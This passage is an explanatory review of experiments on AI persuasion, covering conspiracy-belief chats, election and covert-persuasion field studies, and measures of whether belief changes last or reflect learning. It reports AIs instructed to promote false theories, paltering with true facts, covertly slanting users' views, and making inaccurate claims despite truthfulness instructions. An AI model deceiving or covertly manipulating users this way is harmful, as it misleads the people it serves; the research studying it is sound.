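Part of the drop came from the chats in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory but never argued for it, which were 14.8% of all the chats where it had that task. Costello and colleagues read 60 of them and found that the AI often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those chats.

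When the AI did make the case, its effect was still 64% as large as the standard model's. Another AI with web access checked the claims and rated 5.9% of them as false, compared with 22.8% for the standard model. The researchers think the AI was *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, an AI can mention a real government cover-up from the 1960s but leave out the reasons to think the current case is different.

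The accuracy instruction narrowed the gap between the groups from 25 points to 16. The remaining gap appeared even though both groups had the same endpoints and heard mostly true claims, so checking an AI's statements one at a time is not enough to show that it is only speeding up people's learning.

### What happened after a correction

Each misled participant then had a second conversation, in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below where people had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, also to below the starting point.

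One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. They rated the idea at 49 before the first conversation, 99 after it and 10 after the correction. Because the same person moved both ways, at least one of the conversations took them away from their endpoint, wherever it was, so the loophole doesn't arise here.

In the first experiment, the misled group finished at about 49. If people simply believed whatever they heard last, the group would have finished at about 43, like the group that heard only the case against. If the two conversations had counted equally and cancelled out, the misled group would have returned to about 55. So the later conversation seems to have counted for more, though the earlier one may still have had some effect.

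This comparison is rough because the correction, unlike the original case against the theory, told people that the AI had deceived them. Anyone who learns that has a good reason to discount what they heard, whatever the order. A cleaner test would give another group the case against the theory first and the misleading case second. If people always believe the last argument they hear, that group would end up believing the theory more than it did at the start. If people weigh the evidence, they should resist the second AI more than people who hadn't heard the case against the theory. None of the four experiments had such a group, and it would be hard to justify sending people home misinformed.

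Even so, a reversal of 19 points in one sitting suggests that the rating people give just after a chat is a poor guide to where they will settle. They will later hear other arguments, from other people and from the news. If recent arguments count most, the shift from a single chat will usually fade. It is less likely to fade for someone who takes every question back to the same AI, because the latest argument they have heard will nearly always be the AI's.

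### Voters in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) applied a two-sided design to real elections. They randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants and took place about two months before the vote, according to the news site AIhub. On a 100-point scale, the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the AI supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, which had 1,530 and 2,118 participants, the AIs moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

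The American figures describe two different groups, Trump voters who warm a little to Harris and Harris voters who warm a little to Trump. Both may be heading for a more moderate view that they would have reached in time. The two-sided argument requires the same kinds of people to end up in different places, so these figures don't establish it.

The researchers' data on voting intentions come closer to that because each group includes supporters of both candidates. The table shows how much more often people said they would vote for a candidate after talking with that candidate's AI than after talking with the rival's. The American figures come from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

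| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The loophole may apply here, at least in the United States. The pro-Trump AI made Trump supporters 2.2 points more likely to vote, on a 100-point scale, than the pro-Harris AI did, and the pro-Harris AI had a corresponding effect of 2.1 points on Harris supporters. Lin and colleagues suggest that the AIs affected opponents mostly by persuading them and supporters mostly by mobilising them. A lukewarm supporter who decides in September to vote might have decided the same in the last week of the campaign. If so, that part of the gap would be acceleration in both groups. Such acceleration is less likely to explain the larger gaps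 in Canada and Poland, where the evidence that the AIs mobilised supporters was weaker and less consistent.

An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances produced shifts as large as the Canadian and Polish ones. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the chatbots changed opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points.

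If both AIs had only been speeding people up, the groups' views should have converged again. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. That third is the part that could be redirection. Election day is a natural choice for *T*, because the view that counts is the one a voter holds when voting. The American conversations took place about two months before election day, so a gap that remained after one month might still have closed by then.

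Another experiment suggests that AI cannot push everybody in both directions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people either had a non-political conversation or talked with GPT-4, which was instructed to strengthen or weaken their existing political views. GPT-4 could weaken people's views but not strengthen them. People who hold a view firmly may already have heard most of the case for it, and they have less room to move up the scale. Participants in the conspiracy experiments started near the middle, with room to move either way, which probably made them unusually good subjects for testing persuasion in both directions.

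In the election experiments, the AIs supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every AI to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who worry that political persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". This difference in accuracy doesn't show that the less accurate side redirected voters while the more accurate side informed them. In the United States, the AI supporting Harris moved opposing voters further than the AI supporting Trump did, and accurate claims may still take a voter far from where they would otherwise have ended up.

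### Would anyone have these conversations?

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and they stayed to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that we can therefore learn little about real influence from such experiments, because a real campaign has to win voters' attention first. During the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

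Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated ads and then lost, and that polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence because many things move an election, and the ads could have helped Republicans slightly in a year that was going badly for them. Ads also can't answer a voter's objections as a chatbot can.

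A chatbot that people already use for other things would not have this problem, because it could wait until a topic came up and then favor one side without saying so. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 participants. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

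Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. When people had to choose a side on the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

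The open conversation shows that people like these were quite willing to change their minds on this policy when an AI put the case to them directly. So stubbornness can't explain why the covert chatbot had less than a tenth of the effect. That chatbot must have had too few chances to persuade people, or made too weak a case when it got one.

A small average effect could mean that covert persuasion is weak or that it is rare. Suppose the policy came up for only one user in ten, and the chatbot moved each of those users by 0.34 standard deviations. The average over everyone would be 0.034. The average would be the same if the policy came up for every user and the chatbot moved them by only 0.034 on average. Covert persuasion would hardly work in the second case. In the first, it would be powerful but rare, and its average effect would grow as people took more of their political questions to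 chatbots.

The comparison probably favors the open conversation somewhat, because that conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use and its effect had less time to fade than the effect of anything the covert chatbot argued in the first week. In the election experiments, only about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, so a later survey would probably have shown a smaller gap between the two.

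The experiment is good evidence that a company could not covertly turn its users against a policy within a couple of months by slanting a general-purpose chatbot. It is less reassuring about slants on subjects people often raise, such as their health or relationships. The experiment also tested an AI that argued against people's views. An AI that agreed with people and pushed them further in the same direction might meet less resistance, although the GPT-4 experiment on strengthening political views gives some reason to doubt this. A shift of one percentage point would be enough to decide a close referendum if most voters used the same chatbot.

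This design also could not have detected any influence that an ordinary chatbot has on people's views. The covert chatbot's effect is a difference from the unmodified chatbot, so any influence present in both groups cancelled out.

### What chatbots do without instructions

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied ordinary chatbots. They simulated 6,000 conversations across five AI models, starting each with a popular question from one of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. An AI played the user in 15 styles, ranging from emotional venting to arguing back. In some conversations the model had instructions to be persuasive, and in the others it had only minimal instructions about how to reply.

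One of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. At least one technique appeared in 7,654 of the 7,657 AI replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 replies that people had written to the same questions on Reddit. The AIs used logical appeals most often (68.9% of their replies), followed by framing (34.3%). The human replies contained more appeals to negative emotion and more personal testimony.

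The rate of almost 100% reflects the breadth of the list as much as the behavior of the chatbots. If giving reasons counts as persuasion, an AI that explains why the sky is blue is persuading, and so is a teacher who explains it. Encouragement is also on the list, and it appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, where most people would want it. Chatbots also tend to write at length, and a long reply is more likely to include at least one technique than a short Reddit comment.

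Poungpeth and colleagues counted persuasive techniques but did not measure belief, which is the main obstacle to using their audit to tell acceleration from redirection. No real person read the replies, so the audit can't show whether anybody would have changed their mind. It also doesn't show which way the replies leaned, because a logical appeal gets the same label whether it might lead someone to the conclusion they were about to reach or to the opposite one. The audit does make it hard to maintain that chatbots use persuasive techniques only when told to, since most of their replies contained a logical appeal and about a third used framing.

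Researchers could extend the two-sided argument to this everyday influence by randomly assigning people to different ordinary chatbots that haven't been instructed to persuade. If two chatbots left similar people with different views on the same question, and the difference remained after those views had settled, then at least one would have redirected some of its users.

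## Does a lasting change of mind show learning?

Acceleration ends when the comparison group catches up, so researchers have to survey both groups again weeks or months after the chat to detect it. They usually report *persistence*, the share of the immediate treatment effect that remains. If the effect shrinks from ten points to seven, persistence is 70%. A high figure does not necessarily show learning, nor a low one a passing impression.

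A lasting change of mind isn't enough to show learning, because false beliefs can last for decades and people often forget true things. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Song, Chae and Groeling, 2026) found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately but that the effect had largely gone within two weeks. Simple reminders made it last longer, which suggests that people had forgotten the correction rather than rejected it. By contrast, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) found that a large amount of balanced, factual information durably raised Republicans' confidence in US elections. Both experiments gave people sound information, so accuracy alone can't explain why only one effect lasted.

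There is little evidence on how long a falsehood learned from an AI lasts. Costello and colleagues had AIs promote conspiracy theories, but had to correct the false claims in the same sitting. The long follow-ups on conspiracy beliefs therefore come from conversations that pushed people towards the evidence, and nobody yet knows whether the falsehoods would have faded faster than those changes in belief.

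### Catching up and falling back

Suppose two groups both rate a policy at 40, and a chat with an AI then raises one group's rating to 50. A later survey might find any of the following.

| After the chat | AI group | Comparison group | Persistence | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison group caught up | 50 | 50 | 0% | Acceleration |
| The AI group fell back | 40 | 40 | 0% | Fading shift |
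| Each moved halfway | 45 | 45 | 0% | Some of each |
| Neither moved | 50 | 40 | 100% | Redirection, unless the comparison group catches up later |
| Both rose by ten | 60 | 50 | 100% | Redirection, or acceleration still under way |

The gap shrinks by the sum of the comparison group's rise and the AI group's fall. In the first three rows, that sum is 10 + 0, 0 + 10 and 5 + 5. Readers need to see the rise and the fall separately, but a researcher who publishes only the gap gives them just the total.

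Even the two groups' levels can mislead if an event affects both. Suppose the AI's influence wears off within a month, and a scandal then raises support for the policy by ten points in both groups. The AI group goes from 50 to 40 and back to 50, while the comparison group stays at 40 and then rises to 50. Someone who surveyed them just after the chat and again at the end, but not in between, would see the pattern in the first row and conclude that the AI had sped up learning. A survey just before the scandal would have shown the AI group back where it started.

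### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported the first major result on whether belief changes last. In its first experiment, 774 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen 60% then had three rounds of conversation with the AI, which had read their reasons and had instructions to talk them out of the theory. The rest talked with it about an unrelated topic. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

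Belief started at about 84 in both groups. It fell by 21% in the treated group, to roughly 66, and by 1% in the comparison group, to roughly 83. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the researchers estimated that the treatment lowered belief by 16.8 points (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the treated group, 27.4% of participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group.

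The researchers contacted everyone again after ten days and after two months. On average, the treated group's belief had hardly changed since the end of the chat on either occasion. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. A second, larger experiment found an immediate effect of 12.3 points but had no long follow-up, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes only from the first.

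That analysis describes how the AI group's beliefs changed over time. The comparison group's later beliefs about the same theories appear only in a graph and a supplementary regression table. The article gives more detail on other conspiracy theories. Participants had also rated 15 well-known ones, and average belief in those they already believed fell by 9.4 points after the AI conversation and by 3.3 points after the unrelated chat. The gap was about 6 points at first and still 5.3 two months later (interval 2.3 to 8.4).

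All this fits the fourth row of the table, in which neither group moves. The comparison group seems unlikely to have caught up eventually on most of these beliefs. The assassination of John F. Kennedy was among the most common subjects, and people have had more than sixty years to hear the case against a conspiracy. If believers would hardly have changed their minds without the AI, then it redirected those it persuaded, relative to the baseline of ordinary life.

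Costello and colleagues also took the lasting effect as a sign that participants had seriously considered the AI's arguments. Psychologists distinguish a "central route" to persuasion, in which people think an argument through, from a "peripheral route", in which they respond to cues such as the speaker's manner. Changes made by the central route tend to last longer. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that participants ended up right, because people can also think hard about a misleading argument and remember it for years.

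The better evidence of learning in this experiment is the accuracy of the AI's claims and the pattern of which beliefs changed, rather than how long the change lasted. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true. In the second experiment, the effect was largest for the most implausible theories, at 16.3 points. The AI did not measurably lower belief among the 1.2% of participants who had named conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. This result deserves little weight because the group was tiny and the interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

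These figures come from the original manuscript, which has since needed correcting. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 given in the original abstract. They still reported that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

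### Replications and longer follow-ups

Other experiments have also found the immediate effect. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes one with 955 participants, in which two rounds of conversation with GPT-4o lowered conspiracy beliefs by about 12 points, whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to an expert. In ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or joined one of two control groups. The AI substantially reduced belief relative to the controls, and ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes the reduction as durable.

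Long follow-ups are rare. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that nearly all experiments measured opinion right after the exchange.

Old conspiracy theories are also a poor test of whether AI conversation speeds up learning, because few believers are on their way to giving them up. A breaking story is more promising. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* examined suspicions about the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, which some Democrats thought was faked and some Republicans thought was an inside job. Within days, the researchers assigned 789 Americans with such suspicions to discuss them with an AI over five turns, discuss an irrelevant topic with an AI, or read a fact sheet about the shooting. Discussing the suspicions with an AI reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other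 two groups.

That is well below the 1.15 standard deviations in the first 2024 experiment, although the comparison is uneven because some of the control group read the facts too. The design is valuable here because belief in a plot was probably changing even without the AI. In the weeks after a shooting, investigators release evidence and journalists test rumours, so many people who suspected a plot in July may have dropped the idea by September without any help. If so, the AI led them to drop it a couple of months sooner. By the two-month mark, however, there had been a second attempt on Trump's life, which could have revived suspicions in every group. Interpreting a later gap would require knowing how far belief had fallen among people who never discussed the shooting with an AI.

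*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, has the longest schedule of repeated follow-ups. Participants discussed legal markets for kidneys or free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, which used utilitarian, duty-based, emotional or narrative arguments. The researcher measured attitudes immediately and again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. All four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes were still there after a week. At seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had an effect, but at eighteen weeks the four kinds combined still showed a change. Pooling the groups makes a small effect easier to detect, so the other arguments may have kept some influence too small to show up separately.

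A second finding in the thesis is harder to reconcile with the view that a lasting change shows learning. People who remembered the AI interaction vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. If the change had lasted because people had learned the argument, those who could still reproduce it should have kept more of the change. People can reach a conclusion sensibly and later forget the reasons, as most have with much of what they learned at school. But a memorable story could sustain an attitude just as well if it were misleading.

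The thesis's abstract mentions no comparison group. That probably matters little for opinions on kidney markets, which few people think about from month to month. But opinion on free trade can change with the news, and without a comparison group that change would look like an effect of the chatbot.

In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) studied repeated conversations, which are closer to how people use chatbots. Each of 770 Italian adults had one ten-turn conversation a week for four weeks, always with the same AI and on the same topic. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics, and health misinformation, and the AIs were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-chat V3 and Mistral Large. The AIs had instructions to point out fallacies in the user's opening arguments and never to let the user change the subject.

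In each of the four weekly measurements, the main question was how much the conversation had changed the participant's opinion, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers don't show the path an opinion took, since someone who answers 30 every week might have moved steadily in one direction, or gone back and forth and finished where they began. They also depend on people noticing their own changes of mind. One other question is more useful because it records a position each week. It asked participants to imagine dividing €100 between themselves and a charity relevant to the topic, and to say how much they would keep.

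All of Carrillo and colleagues' participants talked with an AI, so the dataset can't show how their beliefs would have developed without one. Researchers can still compare the four AIs, because the study randomly assigned each participant to one of them.

### How fast does the effect wear off?

The results for political issues are less durable than those for conspiracy theories. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month in one set of conversations and 42% in another. A simple way to project such figures forward is to assume constant exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size every day. The share left after *t* days is then

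*r*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the half-life, the time in which the effect halves. If 36% is left after 30 days, *h* = 30 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.36), or about 20 days. If 42% is left, the half-life is about 24 days. After two months the shares would be 0.36² and 0.42², or 13% and 18%. After ten months, less than a fiftieth of one per cent would remain.

The conspiracy effect did not follow this curve. With a half-life of 20 to 24 days, the 16.8-point effect would have shrunk to 2 or 3 points by the second month, but the treated group's beliefs had barely changed since the conversation. The difference may come from the topics. People often hear arguments about taxes and immigration, and many of those arguments will contradict what the AI told them. Hardly anyone comes across a new defence of their favourite theory about Kennedy unless they look for one.

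Political effects may not follow the curve either. In the separate British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months. Constant decay at the one-month rate would have left about 1% by the fifth month. The AIs and issues differed, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the decline slows.

There is a good reason to expect that. An average effect combines people who forget the conversation within days with others who absorb the argument and keep it. Once the forgetful have returned to their old views, the average stops falling so quickly. If a share *f* of the effect never decays, the curve becomes

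*r*(*t*) = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

One follow-up cannot determine both *f* and *h*. If 39% of the immediate effect remains after a month, the effect could be decaying toward zero at a constant rate, or it could be leveling off at 30% of its initial size.

| Points remaining | Just after the chat | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant decay | 10 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
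| Levels off at 30% | 10 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

A third measurement separates them. If *a* is the share left after one month and *b* the share left after two, then *f* = (*b* − *a*²) / (1 − 2*a* + *b*). Constant decay makes *b* equal to *a*², so *f* is zero. With *a* = 0.39 and *b* = 0.31, *f* is 0.30. The two curves differ by only 1.6 points at two months, so the researchers would need a large sample. A later survey would make the difference easier to see.

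The size of the plateau matters more than the half-life for telling acceleration from redirection. An effect that decays to zero leaves no lasting redirection of average belief, but one that levels off at three points might.

### Ads, op-eds and doorstep conversations

Political scientists had found a similar range of results before chatbots. Hill, Lo, Vavreck and Zaller (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, studied television advertising in American elections and found that most of its effect disappeared quickly, although some of the effect in the 2000 presidential campaign lasted at least six weeks. They explained this by proposing that some viewers were answering from short-term memory of the ad, while others had updated their overall opinion of the candidate when they saw it. Much the same mixture would make the effect of an AI chat level off.

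Newspaper op-eds have longer-lasting effects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five op-eds or none. The effects fell by roughly half in the first ten days, then changed little through day 30. GPT-4o's political conversations retained 36–42% of their effect after a month, so they seem to wear off at roughly the same rate as op-eds.

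In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent canvassers to talk with voters in South Florida about prejudice against transgender people. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, and the canvassers encouraged voters to recall times when others had judged them for being different. Prejudice fell and was still lower three months later. The canvassers mainly got voters to see things from another person's point of view, and the study didn't quiz voters on facts. An attitude can evidently stay changed for months without the person learning many new facts.

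### Who comes back, and what they remember

Long follow-ups lose participants. In the first 2024 conspiracy experiment, 32.1% of the treated group and 31.1% of the comparison group were missing after two months. The treated participants who stayed had started with about the same beliefs as those who left. These similarities are reassuring, but they don't show what the missing participants believed by then. Someone who had gone back to their theory might have been less willing to take part again.

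If all the missing participants had returned to their old beliefs and the rest had kept the full effect, the average effect at two months would be about 11 points instead of 17, which is still large. Costello and colleagues made a similar calculation and got 12.7 points, but they counted only 14% of participants as missing, well below the share missing at two months. The problem is worse in *Talk2AI*, where 2,644 people registered and only 770 completed everything and passed the quality checks. People willing to argue with an AI for four weeks may respond to it differently from most people.

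Dropout can also hide the comparison group's catching up. If people in that group lose interest in their theory and then ignore the follow-up survey, only the committed believers will remain, and the unaided change in belief will look smaller than it is.

People's memory of their own answers has a similar effect. A participant who remembers answering 60 after the chat may answer 60 again to seem consistent, which would make a fading shift look permanent. Someone in the comparison group who remembers answering 85 may repeat it even if they have begun to doubt the theory. Both errors make redirection look more likely than the alternatives. Few people will recall an exact number after two months, but many will remember roughly which side they took. Researchers could check for this by leaving out the rating just after the chat for a random half of participants, who would then have no answer from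 that point to repeat.

Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. They can easily guess that answer after an AI has spent eight minutes arguing against a conspiracy theory, and just as easily when the same researchers ask again two months later, so a lasting change in their answers doesn't rule this out. One possible test is whether people also lower their ratings of conspiracies that really happened, as they might if they were only trying to sound sceptical. Costello and colleagues included three real conspiracies in their list. Participants who had discussed their theory with the AI became slightly better than the others at telling the true conspiracies from the false, by 1.5 points, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

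To deal with this problem, Broockman and Kalla recruited voters for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys. People who answered three months later therefore had little reason to connect the questions with the stranger who had come to their door.

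## Can accuracy scores separate learning from misdirection?

Follow-up surveys can show that a belief lasted, but false beliefs can last too. When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether a conversation taught people anything by comparing their beliefs with that answer. They can use the answer as the endpoint instead of waiting months for a comparison group to catch up.

### When the truth can replace the endpoint

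The substitution works if people would have found the answer under the chosen baseline. Someone who isn't sure whether crime rose last year could look it up in a few minutes, so if the baseline is their own research, their endpoint is the official figure. An AI that gives them that figure has saved them a search. If it gives them a wrong figure and they go on believing it, it has redirected them.

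The substitution fails when people left alone would stay wrong. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts and tried them on 90 students. The students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, and only 19% were right on the hardest question. Few people look up a puzzle they think they have solved, so most of the wrong answers would probably have stayed wrong. An AI that permanently corrected those answers would make the students more accurate, but it would also redirect their beliefs compared with what they would have believed in ordinary life.

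| Where the person was heading | AI moves them towards the truth for good | AI moves them away from the truth for good |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Acceleration | Redirection |
| A false belief | Redirection | Acceleration, if this is the same false belief |

Accuracy can separate learning from misdirection for everyone in this table. It separates acceleration from redirection only for the people in the first row.

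### Scoring a belief

Counting right answers treats a lucky guess and a firm conviction alike. The *Brier score* takes confidence into account. It is the squared distance between the probability *p* that a person gives a claim and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a chat moves a person from 60% to 75%.

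| | Score at 60% | Score at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.16 | 0.0625 |
| The claim is false | 0.36 | 0.5625 |

Moving a person's confidence in a claim from 60% to 75% improves their score by about 0.10 if the claim is true and worsens it by about 0.20 if it is false. An AI that moved people this way on many claims would improve their average score only if more than 67.5% (the midpoint between 60% and 75%) of the claims were true.

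Squaring the distance gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true gets the best expected score by saying 70%. If the penalty were the plain distance, they would do best by saying 100%.

The test has to include false claims as well as true ones. Otherwise an AI that makes people more willing to agree with anything will appear to teach them well. *Discernment*, a person's average belief in true statements minus their average belief in false ones, addresses this problem. Suppose people start at 60 for the true statements and 40 for the false, a discernment of 20. If a chat raises both averages by 15 points, discernment is still 20 and people have only become more credulous. If it moves the averages to 75 and 30, discernment rises to 45.

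### A test without an answer key

Both measures require researchers to know which claims are true. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that doesn't require this knowledge. It relies on a property of *Bayesians*, people who revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. A Bayesian can expect to change their mind but cannot expect to change it in a particular direction. If they knew that tomorrow's evidence would, on average, raise their confidence in a claim from 40% to 60%, their confidence should already be 60%.

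Let *p*₀ be someone's probability before the evidence and *p*₁ their probability after it. Augenblick and Rabin define *movement* as (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² and *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at complete certainty. A little algebra gives

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2*p*₀ − 1)(*p*₀ − *p*₁).

For a Bayesian whose starting belief is correct, *p*₀ − *p*₁ averages zero, so the right-hand side does too. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, which means people should, on average, change their minds only as much as they become surer. The two groups below both start at 0.4.

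| | Average movement | Uncertainty before | Average uncertainty after | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half go to 0.6, half to 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Everyone goes to 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The first group passes. The second fails because its members changed their minds just as much without becoming any surer, and all in one direction. This failure isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation, although a persuasive AI that always argues the same side could easily produce this pattern.

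But the group would also fail if their starting beliefs were wrong. The test assumes that 40% of the claims people rate at 40% are true. If most of those claims are actually true, good evidence should move nearly everyone up. In Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiment, believers' ratings fell from about 84 to 66 after they heard almost entirely accurate claims. They would almost certainly fail the test, because their ratings moved a long way towards 50%, where uncertainty is highest.

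People also fail this test without any AI. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their beliefs moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. Part of the reason may be that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If so, a chat full of weak arguments could move beliefs too much even if the AI were perfectly honest.

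Passing the test also proves little. People who start at exactly 50% always pass, because 2*p*₀ − 1 is then zero. If everyone goes from 50% to 75%, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625, even though everyone moved in the same direction. The test is therefore poorly suited to experiments that recruit people who are unsure, as the two-sided experiments on conspiracy theories did.

A two-sided experiment could also pass the test when the side the AI argues is unrelated to the truth. Suppose a coin toss decides the side, and the AI moves half the people from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other half from 0.4 to 0.2. These are the numbers in the first row of the table, even though the coin toss has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. Researchers can detect this by adding the true answer as the last step in each person's beliefs. The movement in that step is the squared distance from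 the person's probability to the outcome, which is their Brier score. If 40% of such claims are true, people who stayed at 0.4 would score 0.24 on average, and those who moved to 0.6 or 0.2 would score 0.28. The test is therefore most useful when researchers eventually learn the answer.

### Accurate claims and accurate beliefs

Most research on AI persuasion has checked the accuracy of what the AI said, not of what people ended up believing. The largest example is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers then used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations on a scale from 0 to 100, counting anything above 50 as accurate. On a sample of claims, the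 AI's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the AIs, and most of the changes that made an AI more persuasive made it less accurate.

| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing it to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
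| Using a second model to pick its most persuasive replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training it on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times the computing power would be 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving the AI personal information about the user added only 0.4 points. The number of factual claims mattered much more, accounting for 44% of the differences in persuasion between conditions. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than ten otherwise.

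Across all conditions, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasion beyond what the total number of claims would predict. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They think the errors are a by-product of packing in so many claims.

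None of this shows whether people left the conversations better or worse informed, because participants rated their agreement with political opinions and nobody tested which facts they believed. The researchers estimated that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average condition. That is roughly 16 true claims and 7 false ones, compared with 5 true and 1 false. A listener might learn more from the more persuasive AI if they can tell which claims to doubt, or they might come away with several new false beliefs. Researchers would have to test what people believe about the facts to find out.

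### A quiz with money at stake

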